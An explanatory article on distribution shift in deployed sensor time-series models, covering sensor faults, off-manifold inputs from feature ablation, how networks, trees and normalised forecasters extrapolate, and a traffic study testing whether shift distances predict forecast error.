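# Distribution shift in deployed time-series models, and why reactions to off-manifold inputs can be mistaken for feature importance

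## What counts as a distribution shift in sensor data, and what is an off-manifold input?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is common in models that use sensor data. Thermometers wear out, radio links drop readings, a factory changes its product, and a model trained on one wind turbine is used on another. The model still returns an answer, but it is hard to know how reliable that answer is. A related problem affects the tests that researchers use to find out which parts of a signal a model relied on. These tests blank out part of the signal, and the altered signal is also unlike anything in the training data.

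### What a time-series model takes in and returns

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time. A time-series model takes in a window, meaning a recent stretch of the series, usually with several channels, one for each sensor. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) represents the window as a table of $n$ time steps by $m$ channels. In one of its tasks, the table holds 96 hourly readings from each of 65 channels of a single wind turbine, 6,240 numbers in all, and the model forecasts the turbine's power output in each of the next six hours. Other models return a class ("worn bearing") or an alarm instead of a forecast.

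To fit such a model, engineers cut a long recording into windows, pair each with its correct answer, and adjust the model until its outputs are close to those answers. The training distribution is the probability distribution those windows came from. Most methods assume that the windows the model receives later come from the same distribution, but Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* that this assumption often fails in practice.

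### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $X$ be the window and $Y$ the right answer. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

where $P(Y \mid X)$ means the probability of $Y$ given $X$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning, defines the three standard kinds of shift by the factor that changes and the factor that stays put.

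In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. A model trained on winter recordings to forecast a pipe's temperature will receive higher readings in summer, but the relationship between the last few hours and the next one stays the same. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, one bearing in a hundred might be failing in the training data and one in ten in an older fleet. A failing bearing vibrates the same way in both, but a classifier trained at the lower failure rate will tend to report too few failures in the older fleet.

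Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same, so identical inputs now go with different answers. In *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset from phones and wearable sensors, the share of participants who reported high stress at a given sleep duration differed between collection years. A model trained on one year's data could therefore misjudge what six hours of sleep imply about stress in another year.

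More than one kind of shift can occur in the same data. In *EmoPhone*, the distribution of sleep duration also differed between years among participants who reported the same state, so $P(X \mid Y)$ changed. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) say in *Drift Happens* that the kinds of shift rarely occur in isolation. For forecasting, *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes a change in the mean, variance or autocorrelation of one series, which can happen between the input window and the period being forecast, from a change in how the other channels relate to the target. The second kind of change requires at least two series.

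Some standard examples of covariate shift can also be hard to classify. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration, along with seasonal changes, as sources of covariate shift. Suppose a new thermometer reads two degrees high and the task is to forecast the pipe's true temperature. A reading of 20 used to come from a pipe at 20 and now comes from a pipe at 18. The old forecast for that reading is now wrong, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed along with $P(X)$. Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on whether $X$ is the true temperature or the thermometer's reading, and the model receives only the reading.

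### A changed process or a faulty measurement

When a reading moves, then, did the pipe change or did the thermometer? Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, writes the reading at time $t$ as

$$y_t = D_t\big(h(x_t) + b_t + n_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the true quantity, $h$ the instrument's response to it, $b_t$ the instrument's bias and $n_t$ random noise. $D_t$ stands for the data path, the chain of links and software between instrument and model, which in good order passes the value on untouched. A change in $x_t$ is a matter for the operators, a change in $b_t$ for a technician, and a change in $D_t$ for whoever repairs the link. A failing instrument and a corrupted data path both leave the physical process as it was and spoil only the record of it, and the term sensor fault covers both.

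A single channel sometimes cannot show whether the true temperature or the sensor's bias has changed. Suppose the instrument responds perfectly and the data path is healthy. An upward step of $a$ in either the temperature or the bias raises the reading by $a$, with the same noise. The recorded series then has the same distribution in both cases, so no test on that series alone can do better than chance. This is essentially Klymenko's proof, and it also applies to distinguishing a slow sensor drift from a slow real trend.

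Knowledge from outside the series, such as how fast the process can change, helps distinguish real shifts from sensor faults. If the process cannot move by more than $\rho$ per sample, a step that completes within $m$ samples can be real only if its size is at most $m\rho$. In Klymenko's simulations, the level of a tank moves by at most 0.15 noise standard deviations per sample, so a real rise of six standard deviations takes at least 40 samples, and a rise of that size within five samples is a sensor fault.

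A second channel helps with the slow cases. Klymenko adds one that measures the rate of change, which a bias in the level sensor does not affect. Summing the rates over time gives a second estimate of the level. A drifting sensor's reading diverges from this estimate in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time. On simulated streams, the method with one channel attributed 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument and most of the rest to the process. With the rate channel, it attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument. The single-channel result follows almost by construction, because the injected drifts were slower than the process itself can change. The two-channel result depends on the simulation keeping the rate channel free of instrument faults, which plant operators can't count on.

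A real change in the process can change the correct forecast, but a fault in the input does not. Windmann and colleagues therefore corrupt the input history in their benchmark and keep the recorded future as the target, so they can attribute the change in error to the fault. They exclude process changes that could be scored only against an unrecorded future, which would have to come from a detailed simulator of the plant.

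### Two thermometers on one pipe

Suppose two thermometers on the same stretch of pipe always agree. Pairs of readings such as (0, 0), (2, 2) and (7, 7) are normal, but (2, 0) never occurs, even though 2 and 0 are both common readings for either thermometer. On a plot of one reading against the other, every real pair falls on the diagonal.

The diagonal is a simple example of a data manifold. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its counterpart in more dimensions, inside a larger space. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data often concentrate near low-dimensional manifolds (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026, *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*). *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this. If $n$ recorded values all follow from $d$ hidden causes plus a little noise, the data can vary in only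 $d$ directions and must satisfy $n - d$ constraints. The two thermometer readings have one cause, the temperature of the pipe, so they must satisfy one constraint, which is that they are equal. An off-manifold input is one that breaks such a constraint, even if each value in it is ordinary on its own.

An extreme reading can still obey the rule, as (50, 50) does even if it lies far beyond anything in the training data. Industrial monitoring has a separate statistic for each case, and *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses both as its industry benchmark. Both statistics start from principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which normal data vary most. Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far a reading lies from the centre along those directions, and $Q$ is its squared distance from them. The reading (50, 50) has a large $T^2$ and a $Q$ of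 zero. The point on the diagonal nearest to (2, 0) is (1, 1), which differs by one degree on each thermometer, so (2, 0) has a $Q$ of 2 and an ordinary $T^2$.

A fixed limit for each sensor would not flag (2, 0). Yamanaka, working with data from a municipal wastewater plant, describes such limits as the simplest technique and a common one. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure*, a manual for monitoring software, gives an example of the same failure with three variables. The first 30 points are ordinary. In the next five, each variable keeps its usual distribution but the correlations between the variables change. The joint chart flags this change, but none of the three single-variable charts do.

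A window of sensor data has many such constraints. Some link channels, as when a turbine's wind speed, rotor speed and power output tend to rise and fall together. Others link neighbouring time points, as with the tank that cannot be full in one reading and empty in the next. *A Diffusion Model for Regular Time Series Generation from Irregular Data* (2025) notes that a single zero may well appear in the middle of a non-zero series but a run of zeros is highly unlikely, so filling gaps with zeros produces "unnatural" neighbourhoods.

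Real signals are also constrained in their frequency content. A motor vibrates at its rotation speed and multiples of it, and outdoor temperature has a daily cycle. Cutting a piece out of a smooth signal leaves two sharp edges, which add energy at high frequencies where the original had almost none.

So a working turbine could produce hardly any of the possible tables of 6,240 numbers. Direct measurements of this fraction are harder to find. *Lifting Manifolds to Mitigate Pseudo-Alignment in LLM4TS* (2025) reports that time series lie on a much lower-dimensional manifold than language, but it compares 768-number encodings that are fed into a language model, so it is weak evidence about raw sensor windows.

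### Three ways of leaving the training distribution

In a natural shift, real conditions change and the sensors measure them correctly. For example, summer arrives, or the plant enters a regime (a recurring operating condition with its own pattern of data, such as weekdays or weekends) that was missing from the training recordings. In a sensor fault, the recorded data is wrong even though the process is running as before. The third kind of change is deliberate blanking of inputs, which people do when they try to explain a model's behavior.

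A feature attribution is a score for how much a time point, segment or channel contributed to a prediction. The true contributions inside a large model are unknown, so researchers check the scores by removing the parts ranked important and measuring how much the prediction changes.

The model needs a full table of numbers, so any removed values have to be replaced with something, such as zero, the channel's mean, noise, or a made-up segment. Many attribution methods also compute their scores this way. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes such masking methods as the dominant kind for time series, and notes that masking introduces out-of-distribution samples. Shuffling a feature's values between examples has the same problem when features are correlated. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) shows a scatter plot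 in which many of the shuffled pairs fall far outside the training data, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already argued that such tests are misleading when flexible models are used with correlated features.

A sensor fault and an analyst's edit can give the model the same input. Suppose the second thermometer sticks at 0 while the pipe warms to 2, so the model receives (2, 0). If both thermometers work but an analyst sets the second reading to zero to see whether it matters, the model again receives (2, 0) and returns the same output. An engineer would attribute the change in output to a fault, while the analyst would interpret the same change as the importance of the second thermometer.

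*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of such a replacement. The replacement deletes information, and it can also be inconsistent with what remains, so that the model treats the input in a way it never treated any training input. The paper is about components inside a model, but replacing a sensor reading can have the same two effects.

Each of the three ways can produce inputs on or off the manifold. Installing a cooler between the two thermometers makes their correct readings differ, which is a natural shift that breaks the old constraint. A fault can also affect several sensors at once. Windmann and colleagues cite an episode in which low battery voltage affected every temperature channel on one buoy. If both thermometers on the pipe read three degrees high, the pair (5, 5) still satisfies the constraint, so comparing them won't reveal the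 fault.

### Where the edge lies

The manifold is an idealisation. Real thermometers disagree by a tenth of a degree or so, which turns the diagonal into a thin band. A reading of (2.0, 2.1) is ordinary, (2.0, 1.5) is odd, and (2, 0) is effectively impossible, but there is no sharp boundary between ordinary and odd. The constraints that Frye and colleagues derive hold exactly only in the limit of small noise. Koulakis and Seibold point out that for realistic data, the generating process is unknown and even the number of dimensions is uncertain. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) says that machine learning researchers often abuse the term "manifold", with no formal guarantee that the low-dimensional shape has a manifold's mathematical properties.

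The data may also lie on several separate manifolds instead of one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that different classes of image lie on disconnected manifolds. Sensor data from a pump that is either on or off might well have the same structure, though the evidence comes from images.

The edge is even less clear where training data are missing. Measuring concept shift means comparing the right answer for an input before and after a change, but an input like (2, 0) has no earlier answer to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift becomes ill-defined where training inputs and new inputs do not cover the same region. Rare conditions cause a milder version of this problem. Wu and colleagues write the training distribution as a weighted sum of hidden domains,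 $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_i \pi_i P^i$. If public holidays have a weight of one per cent, a holiday window is inside the training distribution, but the model had very little holiday data to learn from.

A yes-or-no answer therefore requires choosing a threshold. For two of the detector statistics, Klymenko sets it at 1.25 times the statistic's 99.9th percentile on the channel's own calibration data, subject to a minimum.

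## What does a model do with an input unlike its training data?

If two thermometers on one pipe read 2 and 0, and no training example shows the correct output for that pair, a model will still return a number, but training does not determine which one. Two models that give the same outputs on every training window fit the training data equally well, however much their outputs differ on other inputs.

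Suppose the model has to report the pipe's temperature. The formulas $x_1$, $x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $3x_1-2x_2$ all have zero error when the two readings agree, as they do in every training pair. For the input (2, 0), they return 2, 0, 1 and 6.

The formula a model learns depends on the model's form and on where training starts. Gradient descent fits the model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Since $x_1=x_2$ in every training pair, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_1-w_2$ never changes. If both weights start at zero, training ends at $w_1=w_2=0.5$. If they start at 0.9 and −0.4, it ends at 1.15 and −0.15. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but for the input (2, 0) the first returns 1 and the second returns 2.3.

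Larger networks are just as unconstrained outside their training data, but their behaviour there still follows patterns. The main ones come from work published between 2018 and 2023 on images, text and simple mathematical functions, so applying them to sensor data takes some care.

### Straight lines and rising confidence

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its output in each is a linear function plus a constant. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the output continues in a straight line once the input is far enough from the data.

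Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside that range explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved a version of the result for two-layer networks trained on squared error, assuming infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In this setting, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. Their experiments showed the same behaviour at other depths, widths and learning rates.

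When a ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line, the size of its error depends on the true relationship. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at the upper edge, so a ReLU network continues roughly along $6x-9$. This line gives 27 instead of 36 at $x=6$, and 171 instead of 900 at $x=30$. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit on both sides.

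The straight line can be correct if the true relationship is also linear. Xu and colleagues prove this for training data that extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Recordings from a plant whose valve stayed at one setting would also leave some directions uncovered, as would readings from the two thermometers, which never varied independently.

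Classifiers can also become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A classifier usually converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. In an outermost region, each score changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the top score and the others grows. With two classes and a gap that grows from zero by 0.1 per unit of distance, the probability of the leading class is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.3% at 50. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this probability approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region.

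That theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Sensor readings are also limited by the instrument's range, but a missing-value code such as −9999 that reaches the model by mistake is far outside most ranges. A model's response to unusual inputs also depends on its architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the distance to each training example, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from every example.

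### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a single value, often close to the best prediction a model could make without looking at the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{c}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(c,y_i)$$

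Here $y_i$ are the $N$ training answers and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the error that training reduces. For squared error, the best constant is the average answer. For a standard classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. A turbine model that behaved this way would forecast the turbine's average output whenever its input was different enough from its training data.

The evidence comes from eight image and text datasets and three loss functions. For each set of new inputs, Kang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish them from training inputs, and measured how unusual the set was by how well the classifier did. The original model's predictions were closer to the constant on the more unusual sets.

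Kang and colleagues also looked inside the networks. A trained layer responds mainly to the few directions that the training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the fixed bias terms dominate the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant.

The drift has exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, moved predictions away from the constant, as did one kind of noise in a model that estimates age from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had come to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A strange input can therefore produce a strong and specific response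 if part of it resembles something the model uses. A fill value that a classifier associates with a class could have the same effect.

On unfamiliar inputs, some networks' outputs continue in a straight line, while others settle on a constant. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. Normalisation layers and softmax outputs keep values bounded, while a regression network with few inputs and without either can diverge. This explanation is incomplete, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks without normalisation layers, and softmax does not prevent the extreme confidence that Hein and colleagues describe.

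The size of the input better explains why the same network can approach a constant on an unfamiliar pattern of ordinary amplitude but change linearly as the amplitude grows. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$. With a bias $b$ added at the end, the output for $\alpha x$ is $\alpha f(x)+b$. If an unfamiliar window $x$ matches the weights poorly, $f(x)$ might be 0.01, so the output is almost exactly $b$. Multiplying the same window by 1,000 changes the output to $b+10$. Kang and colleagues' theory limits the length of the input vector to 1, whereas the other two theorems let it go to infinity.

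For sensor data, this suggests that a scrambled window within the normal range would tend to pull the prediction towards the constant, while a huge spike would push it away.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a related limit for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that receive a table of labelled examples together with the new case. If the new case is so far from the examples that the model weights them all about equally, the prediction no longer depends on the case. The paper presents this as the end point of a trend, not as a description of any experiment.

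### Trees hold their last value

A decision tree uses a series of thresholds to sort inputs into groups and predicts one fixed value for each group, typically the average target value of its training examples. If the highest threshold for temperature is 28, readings of 29, 45 and 9,999 all fall on the same side of every threshold and get the same prediction. Random forests average many trees and boosted models add them up, so their predictions also stop changing beyond their outermost thresholds.

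This follows from the tree's structure, however the tree was trained, as long as each group has a fixed value. Some trees instead fit a linear formula in each group, and their predictions continue along a line. The value that an ordinary tree holds comes from the training examples near the edge, whereas in Kang and colleagues' networks it comes from the average of all the data.

Trees also have to produce an output for (2, 0). Any threshold on the first thermometer splits the training pairs exactly as the same threshold on the second would, so a tree can use either. A tree that happens to use only the first treats the pipe as being at 2 degrees, and the second reading has no effect on the output.

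### How per-window normalisation works

Many recent forecasting models change the input before any of these patterns can apply. They rescale each window by its own mean and standard deviation, forecast in the rescaled units, and convert the result back. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, write such a forecaster as

$$u=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)},\qquad f(x)=m(x)+s(x)\,g(u)$$

Here $x$ is one sensor's window, $m(x)$ its mean, $s(x)$ its standard deviation, $u$ the rescaled window and $g$ the rest of the model. For the readings 18, 20 and 22, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation about 1.63, so $g$ receives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If $g$ returns 2, the forecast is $20+2\times1.63$, or about 23.3.

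Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, is a widely used version. It adds a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ for each channel, and it adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero:

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{x-m(x)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \hat{y}=\sqrt{s(x)^2+\varepsilon}\;\frac{h(z)-\beta}{\gamma}+m(x)$$

The network $h$ takes $z$ as input, and the second formula reverses every step of the first. Since $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for all windows, we can treat them as part of $g$. RevIN therefore has the form above, apart from $\varepsilon$.

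Such a forecaster has an exact property. For every $a>0$ and every $b$,

$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b$$

To prove it, multiply a window by $a$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x)+b$. The standard deviation becomes $a\,s(x)$, because adding a constant does not change the spread. The rescaled window is then

$$\frac{ax+b-(a\,m(x)+b)}{a\,s(x)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}$$

which is what $g$ received before. Its output is the same, and converting back gives $a\,s(x)\,g(\cdot)+a\,m(x)+b=a\,f(x)+b$. The proof requires $s(x)>0$, so it excludes a perfectly flat window. Bishi and colleagues take the property from earlier work on image denoising and apply it to forecasters.

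They also found that the property holds, up to rounding, in the released weights of two time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. With Chronos-2, doubling a real traffic window exactly doubled the forecast. Adding 1,000 to the readings changed the average error by 0.78%, which they attribute to bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. TimesFM computes running statistics over successive patches of the window instead of one mean and standard deviation, but its largest relative deviation was still below 2 in 10 million.

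Normalisation also limits which unusual inputs can reach the network. The squares of the rescaled values always add up to the number of readings $n$, so a window of 512 readings has length $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$ as a vector. A high level or large amplitude in the raw data therefore cannot move the input to $g$ far from the origin, but unfamiliar shapes can still reach $g$. If $g$ responded to one by returning a constant $c$, the forecast would be $m(x)+c\,s(x)$, which follows the recent average of that series rather than the average of the training data.

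### What normalisation hides

Some models produce forecasts that shift and scale with their inputs. If a pipe becomes ten degrees warmer and stays that way, its past readings, future readings and forecast all rise by ten degrees, so the error stays the same. If all readings double, the forecast also doubles, so the absolute error doubles but the relative error stays the same. A large change in the raw data can therefore be harmless to such a model, as Bishi and colleagues found in their traffic study.

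The same equation also passes sensor faults into the forecast in full. If the thermometer starts reading three degrees too high while the pipe's true temperature stays the same, the forecast rises by three degrees. A fault that halves the readings halves the forecast.

In a model with several channels, the effect of a faulty sensor depends on which channel it feeds. If the model rescales each channel separately and converts the output back with the target's own statistics, rescaling removes a constant bias in any other channel before it reaches the network, along with the evidence of the fault. Two thermometers that run three degrees apart give identical rescaled windows, so $g$ cannot detect that they disagree. It also cannot distinguish a bearing at 40 degrees from one at 90 if their fluctuations have the same shape, which is a serious loss if the task is to warn of overheating.

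Only changes that affect the whole window equally are hidden in this way. Take a temperature with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, and replace one reading in ten with zero. The mean falls to 18 and the standard deviation rises to

$$\sqrt{0.9\times1^2+0.9\times0.1\times20^2}\approx6.1$$

The variation in the remaining readings shrinks to about a sixth of its usual size. An analyst who replaces part of a window with zeros therefore also changes the rescaled value of every reading left in place.

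### The nearly flat window

A window of data from an idle machine may have a standard deviation of 0.001. Normalizing the window by dividing by that value turns a meaningless jitter of 0.01 into ten standard units, the amplitude of a major event.

A jitter inside the window also raises the standard deviation a little, so one such reading among 512 comes out at about nine units instead of ten. A sensor that is stuck except for one flicker is a more extreme case. If the flicker has size $d$, its distance from the mean is $d(n-1)/n$ and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{n-1}/n$. Their ratio is $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 22.6 for 512 readings, regardless of $d$, so a flicker in the last decimal place and a jump of fifty degrees give the network the same input.

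The constant $\varepsilon$ in RevIN limits this. Its public code sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, which is also the default in several normalisation layers of the neural-network library PyTorch. With a variance of $10^{-6}$, the divisor becomes $\sqrt{1.1\times10^{-5}}\approx0.0033$, and the jitter of 0.01 becomes three units instead of ten. However, this protection depends on the unit of measurement. If the same temperatures are recorded in thousandths of a degree, the variance is 1, $\varepsilon$ is negligible, and the jitter is ten units again. Because $\varepsilon$ does not scale with the data, the equation $f(ax+b)=af(x)+b$ is only approximate once $\varepsilon$ is included, and the approximation is worst for nearly flat windows.

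After rescaling, Chronos-2 also applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which leaves small values nearly unchanged and compresses large ones, so ten standard units become about 3.0. It reverses this transformation on the output. The compression makes the jitter less extreme, but it cannot restore the information that the jitter was tiny before rescaling.

For a forecaster the damage may be slight, because the last step multiplies the output by 0.001, which shrinks the jitter back down. A restart of the machine is a bigger problem, because $g$ would have to return 5,000 to forecast a rise of five degrees from such a window. A classifier or an alarm usually has no final rescaling step, so nothing shrinks the amplified jitter before the decision.

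### A test with raw and normalised inputs

*Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how models with and without normalised inputs respond to altered series. The models answer questions about a time series in words and mostly do not forecast. One received a line plot with its numerical axis. Another received an image built from overlapping stretches of the series, rescaled so that the lowest value was 0 and the highest 1. A third received both.

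On 2,020 multiple-choice questions whose answers do not depend on absolute values or sampling rate, the plot-only model scored 52.7% on unaltered series and 48.9% after an upward shift of five standard deviations. The model with the rescaled image barely changed, scoring 44.7% before the shift and 44.9% after. Noise as strong as the signal lowered both models' scores by more than nine percentage points. The model with both images had the highest accuracy under every alteration, though rescaling still affected it. Dividing the series by ten instead raised the plot-only model's score to 58.2%.

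These two models differ in much more than normalisation, since only one of their input images is a plot. A second experiment isolates normalisation better. Zisling and colleagues compared two models that both received a short-time Fourier transform, a picture of how a signal's frequency content changes over time. The first model's transform was computed from raw readings, and the second's from readings rescaled by their mean and standard deviation. On 746 questions with unaltered series, the models scored 74.5% and 73.9% respectively.

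| Alteration of the series | Raw, change in points | Normalised, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| Shifted up by 5 standard deviations | −11.1 | −1.1 |
| Shifted down by 5 standard deviations | −9.7 | −0.9 |
| Noise with 1/100 of the signal's power | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Noise with 1/10 of the signal's power | −10.6 | −20.1 |
| Noise with the signal's power | −20.6 | −31.8 |
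| Resampled to 256 points | −1.3 | +2.9 |
| Resampled to 2,048 points | −9.2 | −8.0 |

With 746 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance. The effect of normalisation on shifts in level is much larger, and the equation predicts it. Normalisation gave no comparable protection against resampling to 2,048 points, which changes the series in a way no choice of $a$ and $b$ can describe.

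The normalised model was also more sensitive to noise at all three strengths, and the reason isn't clear. Noise raises the standard deviation, so the signal is smaller after rescaling, but noise with a hundredth of the signal's power raises the standard deviation by only 0.5%, far too little to explain a loss of 7.4 points.

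## Does the size of a shift predict how badly a model will fail?

A forecasting model's errors become known once the forecast period has passed, but the errors of a model that classifies bearings may not be known until an inspection months later. Engineers who can't wait that long often monitor the inputs instead. They compare incoming readings with a reference set, such as readings from the training period, and raise an alarm when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. This practice assumes that a larger distance usually means a larger error.

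### Two common distances

The Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of equal size is easy to compute by hand. Sort both sets, pair the smallest reading with the smallest, the next with the next, and average the absolute differences. For the sets 18, 20, 22 and 19, 23, 24, the differences are 1, 3 and 2, so the distance is 2. The general formula is

$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|du$$

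where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value below which a fraction $u$ of the reference readings lie, and $G^{-1}(u)$ is the same for the new readings.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

$$D=\max_x\left|F(x)-G(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the shares of reference and new readings at or below $x$. In the example, all three reference readings are at or below 22, but only one of the three new readings is, so $D=2/3$. The Wasserstein distance has the same unit as the readings and no upper limit, while $D$ lies between 0 and 1.

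Adding 100 to every reference reading gives 118, 120 and 122. The Wasserstein distance is then 100, and $D$ is 1, its maximum. If the true future values also rise by 100, a forecaster with per-window normalisation makes the same error as before.

Both distances can also miss a harmful change, because they don't depend on the order of the readings. If the morning rush moves from eight o'clock to eleven, a day's readings may be the same numbers in a different order. Both distances are then zero, but a forecaster trained on the old timing could be badly wrong.

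### Nine shifts in traffic data

Bishi and colleagues tested whether distance predicts error for Chronos-2 and TimesFM, using both models as released, without further training. Their data came from 1,248 road sensors in three datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain speeds recorded every five minutes, and LargeST-SD contains vehicle counts recorded every 15 minutes. The models received the last 512 readings from each sensor and forecast the next 12.

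In each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a held-out group in another location. They computed the Wasserstein distance for each sensor and averaged the results. Degradation was the relative change in mean absolute error, so a negative value means the forecasts improved.

| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 distance | Chronos-2, change in error | TimesFM, change in error |
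|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 mph | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 mph | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| METR-LA | New location | 5.5 mph | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 mph | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 mph | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| PEMS-BAY | New location | 3.5 mph | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 vehicles | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 vehicles | −33.7% | −35.2% |
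| LargeST-SD | New location | 92.6 vehicles | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, yet both models' errors fell. Weekends had the smallest distance in LargeST-SD, but errors rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM. The increase for TimesFM is uncertain, because its interval was −2% to 20% when Bishi and colleagues resampled the calendar days. The interval for Chronos-2 was 13% to 45%.

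Most of the increase in error occurred on Saturdays, when the error of Chronos-2 rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The length of the input may explain this. At 15-minute intervals, 512 readings cover 128 hours. For a forecast made at noon on a Saturday, the input starts at 4 a.m. on Monday and contains little besides weekdays. On a Sunday, it includes a whole Saturday. If so, the Saturday input is quite ordinary, and the unusual part is the period being forecast.

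The weekend shift also changed which model was best. Bishi and colleagues ranked six models by their error on weekdays and again on weekends, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of pairs of models in the same order both times and $n_d$ the number in reversed order. For the LargeST-SD weekends $\tau$ was 0.333, which means that 5 of the 15 pairs reversed. Chronos-2 fell from second place to fifth, and a historical average, a simple forecast based on past averages, overtook both foundation models. In the other eight settings $\tau$ was at least 0.867. An engineer who chose Chronos-2 on weekday data would therefore have had a worse weekend forecast than the simple average gives. The same study's attempts to repair Chronos-2 by adapting it to the incoming data also failed.

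### What nine settings can and cannot show

Across the nine settings, averaging the two models, the rank correlation between distance and degradation was −0.47. A value of 1 would mean that larger distances always went with larger increases in error, and −1 would mean the reverse. The p-value was 0.20, so a random ordering would give a correlation at least this strong about one time in five. Using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic or the difference in means instead of the distance gave correlations of −0.25 and −0.41, respectively, also with high p-values.

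With only nine settings, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to give a p-value below 0.05, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Settings from the same dataset are also not independent. The negative sign depends heavily on the three off-peak shifts, which all have the highest distance because Bishi and colleagues divided each distance by the largest in its dataset. Without those three, the correlation is about +0.14.

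So the study is weak evidence about the general relationship, and it covers only traffic. It is better evidence against using these distances to set priorities. An engineer who ranked the LargeST-SD shifts by distance would have checked the off-peak hours first and the weekends last.

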